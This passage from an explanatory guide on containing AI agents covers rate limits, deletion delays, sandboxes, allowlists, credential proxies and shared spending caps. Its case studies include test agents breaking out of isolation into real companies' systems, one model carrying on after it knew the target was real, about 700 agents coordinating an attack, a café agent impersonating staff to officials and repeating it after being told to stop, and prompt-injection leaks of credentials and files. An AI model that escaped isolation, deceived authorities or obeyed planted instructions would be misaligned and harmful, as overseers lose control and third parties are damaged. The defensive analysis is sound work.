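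The delay before a deletion takes effect has to be longer than anyone might take to notice it. A 48-hour delay that starts at six on Friday evening ends at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before the staff return. Over a four-day holiday weekend, they would be away for 111 hours.

### When slowing the agent does not help

A rate limit cannot prevent a catastrophe that takes only one action. Any limit that allowed one deletion would have let the PocketOS agent delete the database. In that case, $h$ in the bound is the value of the whole database, and lowering $r$ makes no difference. To prevent the loss, the owner has to remove the permission, require approval or make the action reversible.

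A delay covers only the operations its designers included. Railway customers can wipe a volume, which erases its contents but keeps the volume. muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a volume. The reply distinguished wiping from deletion and offered the 48-hour recovery period only for deletion. According to Railway's guide to database backups, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups. So an agent with permission to wipe a volume could destroy the data even if it isn't allowed to delete the volume or its deletions are delayed.

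Some harm grows after the action that caused it. Suppose another agent edits the shop's prices, and each wrong price loses £1 an hour until someone corrects it. If the agent can make $b$ changes at once and $r$ an hour after that, and each loses $g$ an hour, the loss after time $T$ is at most

$$g\left(bT + \frac{rT^2}{2}\right)$$

The first changes do harm for the whole period and later ones for less, which is why the second term has a factor of one half. With a burst of ten and six more changes an hour, the loss is at most £13 after one hour but £12,537 after the 63-hour weekend. The number of wrong prices rises steadily, but the loss rises roughly with the square of the time, so taking twice as long to notice the errors can nearly quadruple the loss.

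Slow errors can also go unnoticed until it is too late to undo them. An agent that makes one mistaken £50 refund a day stays well below its rate limit but costs the shop £18,250 in a year. If the agent corrupts a customer's record, every later backup will contain the error. Railway keeps monthly backups for three months, so an owner who relies on them and finds the error after four months may have no correct copy left.

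A delay is useful only if someone notices in time. Railway emails the owner a link for restoring a deleted volume, but Knight's staff received 97 emails and did not act on them, and an agent that manages the owner's inbox might archive the message. *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project* (santiago-restrepo, 2026) describes a customer who returned in August to a project left idle since about February and found both storage volumes gone, including the only copy of a database. Railway replied automatically that the subscription had lapsed and that customers had no way to recover the data. The reply did not mention a recovery period, and 48 hours would hardly have helped someone who was away for months. For irreplaceable data, the owner can require a person to confirm the deletion when the delay ends, and keep the data if nobody answers.

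## Sandboxes and network boundaries

Rate limits and delays cover only actions that go through the shop's tools, so an agent that can also run its own programs may have other routes to money or data. A sandbox closes these routes. The agent's programs start with access to almost nothing, and the owner opens only the few routes the work needs, which makes it much more practical to meter each one.

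### What a sandbox separates

A sandbox can isolate an agent's programs from parts of the host, the computer they run on. It can hide files or make them read-only, stop the programs from inspecting or interfering with other running programs (processes), block network connections, and keep passwords, keys and tokens out of reach.

The strength of the separation depends largely on what the sandbox shares with the host, especially the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program relies on it to open a file, start another program or make a connection. In an operating-system sandbox, the agent's programs run directly on the host, and the kernel blocks any request that breaks the owner's rules. A container gives the programs their own files, process list and network settings, but normally uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own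 kernel. Software called a hypervisor gives it a share of the host's hardware.

| Type | Shares with the host | Has of its own | Where a flaw could let a program out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | A set of rules | The kernel or the rules |
| Container | Kernel, and any shared folders | Files, process list, network settings | The kernel or the container software |
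| Virtual machine | Hardware, and any shared folders | Kernel, files, process list, network settings | The hypervisor or anything shared |

Some containers have extra protection, such as gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself so that few reach the host's kernel. Virtual machines separate programs more strongly than ordinary containers do, but they take longer to start because each loads a whole operating system.

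A sandbox that isolates only files or only the network does little good. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with an open network connection can send out any secret file it can read. An agent with no connection of its own, but with free use of the host's files, can gain network access by changing files that other programs depend on.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in the sandbox of its coding agent, Claude Code, can by default change files only in the current project folder but can read almost everything on the computer. Only the network rules then stop those commands from sending out a password stored elsewhere. Under these defaults, an agent in the position of the one at PocketOS could have read the Railway token, but it could not have sent the deletion request unless somebody had approved Railway's address. A developer who uses Railway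 every day might well have approved it. An owner can also block reading files outside the project, which would hide the token if it was stored there.

### Three boundaries for three kinds of user

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the boundaries around three products that use the company's Claude models. Few companies publish such detail. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed it in a blog post of the same title, because he finds it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without thorough documentation.

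The chat service claude.ai can run Claude's code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' data separate. The agent can do little damage there, but it also can't work on the user's own files or keep its workspace files between sessions.

Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine because a coding agent needs access to the developer's files and command line to be useful. At first, Anthropic let the agent read files freely but required the developer's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Most developers know enough to judge such requests, but they approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox in which the agent can run commands and change project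 files without asking, but has no network access by default.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. According to the 2025 announcement, this figure applies only to use within Anthropic, and neither account explains which tasks it covers or how the company measured it. The figure also measures interruptions, not damage. Fewer prompts make the agent more convenient and may lead users to read the remaining ones more carefully, but they are safe only if the sandbox contains the agent.

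Claude Code's sandbox covers commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which have separate permission rules. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask the user to let the command run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. An owner who depends on the sandbox should change this default so that work stops when the sandbox fails to start.

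Like a cap, a sandbox works only if it takes effect before the software inside it handles anything from an untrusted source. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before asking whether the user trusted that folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before acting on the material.

Cowork, the third product, does general office work in a folder that the user selects. Its users often cannot read commands, so asking for their approval would give little protection. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine that could access only the chosen folder and a settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletion. The last option would presumably still let an agent replace a document's text with nonsense.

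Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part of the agent that runs the model outside and left the code that the agent executes inside. Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still controls that code's access to files and the network. It also moved out locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other programs. They now run like any other software on the user's computer, so the virtual machine no longer limits what they can do.

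An exercise in February 2026 shows why Anthropic wants a boundary even for expert users. A researcher on its internal security team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A rule against reading the credentials file, or a block on the outside address, would have prevented the leak whoever gave the instruction. The exercise repeated a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often such tricks succeed in general.

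### Lists of allowed addresses

Most agents need some network access, and owners often grant it through a list of allowed addresses. Cowork's list included the address of Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could lead Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because it went to an address on the list.

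Anthropic now treats each entry in its list of permitted addresses as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to reach an address is permission to use every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but the address that answered Claude's requests also accepted file uploads from any customer.

The shop would have the same problem if it allowed its agent to contact a payment company. The company might use one address for issuing refunds, downloading customer details and changing the bank account that receives the shop's income. A scoped credential can limit what the agent does in the shop's name, but it would not have prevented the leak from Cowork, because the upload used the attacker's credential. The owner has to restrict both which credentials outgoing requests may carry and what each one permits.

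Anthropic's remedy is a proxy, a program that outgoing traffic must pass through. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine and accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that machine, so it rejects a request with anyone else's key. The check happens there because a server receiving such a request could not tell it apart from one sent by any other customer.

Such checks require the proxy to read the request. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the destination's name and does not inspect the encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can therefore let data leave. An owner who needs a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but must then decide which of a site's functions to allow. For a site with hundreds of functions, this is much more work than adding its address to a list.

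The proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed in Cowork, while the hypervisors and other widely used components had been reliable across its products. Anthropic attributes that reliability to the many years attackers have spent testing them. A company that builds its own sandbox from standard parts would benefit from spending most of its review on the code that joins them.

### Secrets outside the sandbox

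An agent cannot leak a secret from a sandbox that has never contained it, whether the agent is careless, deceived or hostile. If the work requires the secret, software outside the sandbox has to use it on the agent's behalf.

Claude Code's web version handles access to GitHub in this way:

1. A program in the sandbox asks a proxy outside to save some changes to the user's project. It identifies itself with a credential made only for the proxy.
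2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes would go to the permitted branch, which is a separate line of work within the project.
3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and sends it on.

Because the GitHub token is kept outside the sandbox, a thief who copied everything inside would not obtain it. The proxy checks each request, but the agent can still misuse the token in any way those checks allow, such as by saving faulty code to the permitted branch. If the shop keeps its payment key outside the sandbox in the same way, it still needs its caps on refunds.

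Keeping secrets outside the sandbox works for those that an agent needs to use but not read. Software outside can add a payment key to a refund request or fill in the customer's address on an email. The method doesn't work for a complaint that the agent has to understand. It also doesn't help if another copy of the secret is inside the sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's stored credentials on the host, but a password in an old spreadsheet enters the virtual machine along with the folder that contains it.

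### Boundary failures in 2026

Several of the most serious failures happened during tests of how well models can attack computer systems. In these tests, a model usually has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers often switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, so safety depends heavily on the boundary around the test.

In July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline during an internal test reached the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models that should have had access only to simulated networks entered the real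 systems of three organisations. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark entered another company's systems during a test in which it was meant to have no internet access. In May, Google's Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company but accessed the protected systems of three real ones, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

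The tests of the Anthropic, Meta and Google models all involved Irregular, a company that evaluates models for their developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also entered a real website during a test at Irregular, separately from the Hugging Face case. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its test environment had internet access by mistake and that a fictional target's name matched a real web address. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents, so the unintended access probably extended beyond the scenario with the badly chosen name.

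Outsiders can do little to settle this. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, objected that outside readers could not disprove anything in Irregular's account because it gives no dates or criteria for checking the improvements. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely but did not say when it would be published.

### Whether isolation itself failed

In the tests at Irregular, the prompts told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and a prompt cannot close it. The tests therefore don't show that models can break out of a closed sandbox. A manager at the security company Forescout wrote in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the instructions "described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another". The false assurance may have made matters worse, since it gave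 the models reason to think that any system they could reach was part of the exercise.

The models' judgement did not reliably make up for the missing boundary. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company, but did not stop. A newer Anthropic test model did stop once it realised this, and Google reports the same of Gemini, but both had already entered real systems. A working block on outside connections would have protected the companies whether or not the models recognised them as real.

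The Hugging Face case is harder to attribute to a mistake in the settings. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service for installing software packages. The sandbox was allowed to contact this service, which had internet access, so the agents were isolated from the internet only as long as the service had no serious flaw. As with the list of allowed addresses, permission to use one function of a service gave the agents access to all the others. The service was a widely used product from another company, so choosing established components is not enough by itself.

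Isolation is still a sound idea after these cases, but a sandbox is only as secure as the weakest system it may contact. Capable agents that keep searching for a way to finish a task are much more likely than ordinary programs to find an obscure flaw in a permitted service. OpenAI has since begun separating its systems so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. Irregular intends to check before each run that its fictional names are still unused. It could avoid some of that work by using web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

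### Why nobody was counting

The connection at Irregular stayed open for months without Anthropic or Irregular knowing it existed. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found it on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

People who believe a boundary is closed have little reason to measure what crosses it. The testers had in effect assumed a cap of zero on internet traffic, but no software enforced that cap or counted the traffic, just as no software enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit.

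For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, and some of them used it for actions the institute had not authorised. One model from OpenAI was involved, along with others from another laboratory. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days later and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. These are only two cases, and the institute may have been more alert because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in four days before the evaluation started. But the institute knew the connection was open and was monitoring the traffic.

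Watching how models behave is also a slow way to discover an open connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including such a case. A small program that tried to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox could have revealed the connection before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

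Continuous monitoring is still necessary because a boundary that is closed at the start can open later. Irregular says that logs from these tests are hard to search for misbehaviour, since the models are supposed to attack things and nearly everything they do looks suspicious. Traffic is easier to judge when a test should have no internet access, because any successful outside connection is a reason to stop. Some of Irregular's tests need controlled access to be realistic, however, so the alarm has to be set to what each test permits. Anthropic blamed the open connection partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and setting such an alarm would require the two companies to agree on the permitted access in writing.

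Alarms also help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs. One team at OpenAI had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

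OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They no longer have to look for the cause first, as Knight's technicians did.

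## Everyday harms that the limits leave to other safeguards

Most of an agent's mistakes fall well within its limits, so they don't trigger them. If the shop's agent refunds £30 to the wrong customer, the £50 ceiling doesn't stop it, and lowering the ceiling to £29 would also block every correct £30 refund. Other safeguards have to deal with these mistakes, because any limit loose enough for the agent to do its ordinary work also leaves room for errors in that work.

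| Ordinary harm | Safeguard expected to catch it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A £30 refund to the wrong customer | A weekly check of refunds against complaints, then a second payment to the right customer | The £30, if the first customer keeps it |
| An email to the wrong person | Training the model to ask when unsure, and a short delay during which the sender can cancel | Whatever the recipient has already read |
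| An afternoon's work overwritten | Saved earlier versions, and tests if the work is code | The hours since the last saved version |
| 300 mugs with the old logo | A person's approval above a set price, and the seller's returns policy | Postage, or the mugs |

These safeguards can be useful without being reliable. If the agent makes 20 wrong refunds of £30 a month and the weekly check recovers nine in ten, the monthly loss falls from £600 to £60. The same success rate would be far too low for a safeguard against deleting the company's only database.

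Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes several safeguards of this kind. Users of its Claude products can allow an action, block it or require approval each time, so an agent might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews the whole plan before work begins instead of approving each step. Anthropic also trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. A company can instruct an agent to flag any expense above $100, but unlike a cap, this instruction works only if the model follows it.

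### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The best theoretical case for this division of labour comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Nobody then has to foresee every difficult case, because developers can train the system on the new cases it handles badly before the losses become serious.

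Christiano compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that acts as people want. His goal is to keep the total shortfall within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

$\rho$ is the most any one decision can change the outcome, assuming the system makes only aligned decisions afterwards. $T$ is the number of decisions, and $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions, before training on one decision can affect later ones. The $O$ means the shortfall grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. The product $\rho k$ is the damage the system can do before retraining.

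Suppose a wrong refund costs at most £50, and the shop's agent makes 40 refunds a day and is retrained every night. Then $\rho k$ is £2,000, which is also the shop's daily cap. If the constant factor is 1, the shortfall is at most £200,000 after 10,000 refunds, or £20 each, and £2 million after a million refunds, or £2 each, so the bound on the total keeps growing while the average per refund falls. The formula gives no useful limit for the first 1,600 refunds, because the bound is at least £50 per refund, which is the most the agent could lose anyway.

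The argument starts from a run in which every decision is aligned, then replaces those decisions with the system's own, one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the losses from these replacements, so it's enough to keep the average loss small, which training can do if it scores decisions correctly. Mathematicians have proved that the usual training method limits the total in this way for convex problems, a simple class. Christiano expects neural networks, which are not in that class, to behave similarly, but he has no proof.

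Caps meet only some of the argument's requirements. They keep $\rho$ small for the harms they measure, and a rate limit reduces the number of decisions an agent makes before someone corrects it. Christiano also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people, and narrow credentials and sandboxes help prevent this. But no limit can ensure that decisions are scored correctly. If the shop trained its agent on customers' ratings, the agent might learn to refund everyone. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective.

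Since $\rho$ covers all later consequences, an email that discloses the customer database is a high-stakes decision even though sending it is free. The same reasoning helps with a puzzle in awestover's *low vs high stakes alignment* about a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless alone. Meeting the first 99 does no harm if the system behaves well from then on, but meeting the last causes the catastrophe. That single decision makes $\rho$ enormous, so the situation was never low-stakes. Christiano had a different worry, that conditions could deteriorate through a thousand small changes that people do not understand.

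A shop that rents a model usually cannot retrain it overnight. It can change the agent's instructions, tools and procedures, but Christiano's argument does not cover those corrections.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, tried this kind of correction in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to press coverage, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

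Claudius offered metal cubes at prices it had not researched, and its steepest financial fall came when it bought a large batch to sell below cost. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

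The small budget kept the possible loss small by limiting how much stock Claudius could buy, and so how much it could give away. But it didn't prevent bad prices, missed profits or the wrong payment details, because none of these counted as spending. The trial also didn't test the budget limit much, since most of the money was left. Claudius's email tool reached only Andon Labs, so it could not have embarrassed anyone by messaging a stranger.

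Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the changes that followed. Newer models ran the shop, and the inventory system now showed what each item had cost. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and could collect payment before ordering. It had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person saw every purchase first. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the checking procedure one of the most effective changes. But it made several changes at once, and its staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

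Review by another agent worked less well. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots.

The two agents nearly made an illegal deal that any reasonable spending limit would have allowed. An employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, and the agents prepared to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. A 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee happened to know about the law and told the agents, which cancelled the deal. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, less than California's minimum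 wage.

Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to exploit the system in their own newsroom. According to a summary of Futurism's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, the agent began with $1,000 and was later allowed to place orders of up to $80 without approval. About 70 journalists had access to it. One of them cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging. All its prices then dropped to zero, as FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) recounts, and this change involved no spending. Within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to the newspaper's account as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, so if the limit was in force by then, a person probably approved the order.

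Accounts of the loss differ. The headline of The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) puts it at hundreds of dollars, while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, writes that the agent ended more than $1,000 in the red. If Toohey is right, the balance fell below zero, so the starting money did not cap the loss. The $80 limit could not have prevented that, since thirteen $80 orders total $1,040.

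### Larger shops

Andon Labs later gave agents much larger budgets. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, received $21,000 to run a café. Futurism, citing an Associated Press story, reported that Mona had spent more than $16,000 and made only $5,700 in sales. Willison (2026) mentions in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff could see each of these small mistakes and put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, but this didn't recover the money.

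Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card to set up and run a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which is far more than the agent's budget. A cap on an agent's spending does not limit what its owner spends to keep it in business. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

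Andon Labs runs these businesses to discover such failures, and people watch them closely. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring the company's vending machines for scams on customers, inappropriate emails and poor performance. An ordinary company that used an agent to save labour might have nobody watching for these problems.

### How often safeguards are present

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available picture of ordinary use. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service other companies use to connect their software to Claude. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, based on the surrounding instructions and conversation. A risk of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Claude also judged whether the agent had safeguards,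 whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Taken at face value, these figures are consistent with leaving everyday harms to other safeguards, because people can correct most mistakes if they notice them.

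However, a model produced all the ratings, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Validation showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat the figures for human oversight as upper bounds. But the figures would miss any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic cannot see. The ratings also do not separate real actions from tests.

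The 80% figure, even if accurate, measures only whether a safeguard existed, not whether it caught anything. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and people can run code to see whether it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Legal letters and medical summaries are harder to check. The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is also per call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so some agents would take them often and others never.

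The study also found that among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. Some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people changing the default setting, which requires approval for every action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

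Watching an agent and intervening works for mistakes that someone can undo, such as an edit to the wrong file, but an email to the wrong person will already have been sent by the time anyone intervenes. Users who approve most actions automatically would therefore benefit from manually approving the few that are irreversible.

### Whose loss counts

The limits in these examples protect whoever set them. Suppose the shop's agent can also charge customers' saved cards, up to £2,000 a day in total, and it mistakenly charges one customer the full amount. The shop refunds the money a week later and loses almost nothing, but by then the customer's rent payment has failed, and the landlord may still hold the customer responsible.

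The shop could reduce this danger by also capping the charges to each customer, which software can enforce as easily as the first limit. With a cap of £50 per person, the same £2,000 would have to come from at least forty people, most of whom could manage without £50 for a week. But the shop doesn't know which customers couldn't, and its ceiling on refunds can also hurt them, for example by delaying the £400 it owes someone for a broken fridge.

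Christiano's argument has the same gap. It limits a total over many decisions, and the total can be small even if one person suffers a ruinous loss. Retraining makes the agent better for later customers but does nothing for those whose losses supplied the training data. They need compensation for the consequences as well as the original sum, including the late fee for the customer who missed a rent payment.

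Losses to other people can also take longer to discover. The shop sees its own balance every day, but it won't learn that an email went to a stranger unless somebody complains. Every message from the agent should therefore include an easy way to reach a person, because a customer who can only complain to the agent that made the mistake may not get it fixed.

Andon Labs protected the people who worked for its agents through their terms of employment rather than through the agents' budgets. Its agent Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day, and did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI system. But according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

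Guaranteed wages did not protect people from everything the agents did. In Stockholm, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after being told to stop, Mona did it again under another colleague's name. The emails cost the café nothing, but they made false statements to a public authority in the names of people who had not written them. Email software that let the agent sign only as itself would have prevented this.

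## Large harms that pass under the caps

The café agent Mona used none of its budget when it sent emails in other people's names. An agent can do much greater harm without exceeding any of its caps. The bound on total harm depends on five conditions, and a cap can still work as its owner intended after one of them fails.

### Cheap actions with large effects

A cap on the number of actions limits harm only if the owner knows the most harm one action can do. Suppose a company makes software for shop tills, and its coding agent may publish one update a day, which two million tills install automatically. If a faulty update disables every till for an afternoon, at a cost of £50 per till, the agent has done £100 million of harm with one permitted action that cost almost nothing.

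The company can improve this limit by counting tills instead of updates. If an update is allowed to reach only 1,000 tills before a person checks how they are running, the loss falls to £50,000. This works only if the fault appears before the check. A fault in the code for end-of-year accounts would probably go unnoticed in June.

Secrets are harder to release in stages, because the first recipient can copy them. In the exercise where Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, each leak took one web request containing a short piece of text. The possible damage depended on what the credentials gave access to and how soon someone revoked them, and a cap on requests doesn't measure either of these.

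A message can also reach more readers than its sender expects. When Anthropic staff shared the text of that attack on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions. Text can also affect later work. Surapani and colleagues describe research in which a few texts planted in a document collection reliably steered a model's answers. An agent that uses such a collection could encounter the same planted instruction in any number of future sessions, although the attacker wrote it only once.

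Persuasion is the extreme case, because an email that persuades someone can cause as much harm as that person has the power to do. An agent might persuade a manager to raise its spending cap, or an official to approve an unsafe product. It could also send a public consultation hundreds of letters under invented names to make a rare opinion look common. To limit the harm from one message, the owner would have to know who might read it and what each reader could do.

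Risk scores don't solve this problem. On Muruaga's scale, which stops at 1, an external email already scores 0.78, so the most dangerous resource possible would use only about 1.3 times as much of the budget. Muruaga acknowledges that the system limits which authority an agent can use, and in what combinations, without checking whether a single authorised action is the right one. If nobody can put an upper limit on the harm an action could do, any cap above zero leaves the possible harm unlimited. The owner then has to remove the permission, require approval for each use, or find a narrower version of the action that can do only limited harm.

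### Many agents over many days

A cap also has to cover the total over all agents and periods. If $n$ agents may each spend $c$ a day for $t$ days, they can spend

$$n \times c \times t$$

One agent with a cap of $500 a day can spend $182,500 in a year. A thousand such agents can spend $500,000 in a day and $182.5 million in a year without any of them exceeding its cap.

A company might accept this because it expects few agents to go wrong at once. If each had a 1% chance of wasting its whole allowance on a given day, the average loss would be $5,000 a day. But when all the agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a single misunderstanding, or text planted on a supplier's website, could affect them all on the same morning. The loss that day could be far above the average.

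Large numbers of agents also help attackers. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on one test of prompt injection. An attacker with that success rate who tried once against each of 1,000 agents would have a 63% chance of deceiving at least one, if the attempts were independent.

Agents that their owner treats as separate may act together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks but would inform the group. The group kept what it had learned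 after a member's budget ran out, so a limit on each agent did not limit what they could achieve together. These budgets were for work on a task, and a hacking test differs greatly from ordinary office work. Even so, the case counts against the baseline assumption in Muruaga's system that only one agent will fail at a time.

### Shared caps

A shared cap limits what a group of agents can spend in total. Suppose the thousand agents normally spend $10 a day each, or $10,000 in total. The company could keep the $500 cap on each agent and add a shared cap of $20,000. The most the company could lose in a day would fall from $500,000 to $20,000, but any one agent could still make an unusual $400 purchase. Lowering every individual cap to $20 would also limit the total to $20,000, but it would block that purchase. The individual caps remain useful because, without them, one faulty agent could spend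 the full $20,000.

A cap over a longer period can be set closer to an agent's normal spending. An agent that spends $20 a day on average may need a daily cap of $500 for its busiest days. Over a year, busy and quiet days balance out, and it normally spends $7,300. Adding a yearly cap of $10,000 limits it to 37% more than normal, whereas the daily cap alone allows 25 times the normal amount.

Software that enforces a shared cap must keep a single ledger of what all the agents have spent and reserve money in it before each payment. When the ledger is unavailable, the agents have to stop or draw on small allowances set aside beforehand. If they fall back on their individual caps instead, anyone who can disrupt the ledger can remove the shared cap.

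The software must also identify which agents belong to the group. An agent that can open a second account or start an unregistered copy could get a fresh allowance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends governing any agent created by another agent for as long as it exists, and generally giving it only part of its creator's authority. Many organisations may not be able to do this yet. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Tracing actions across several companies is harder, because each company verifies only its own part of the chain. A fraudster who misused agents at ten companies could stay within every company's shared cap.

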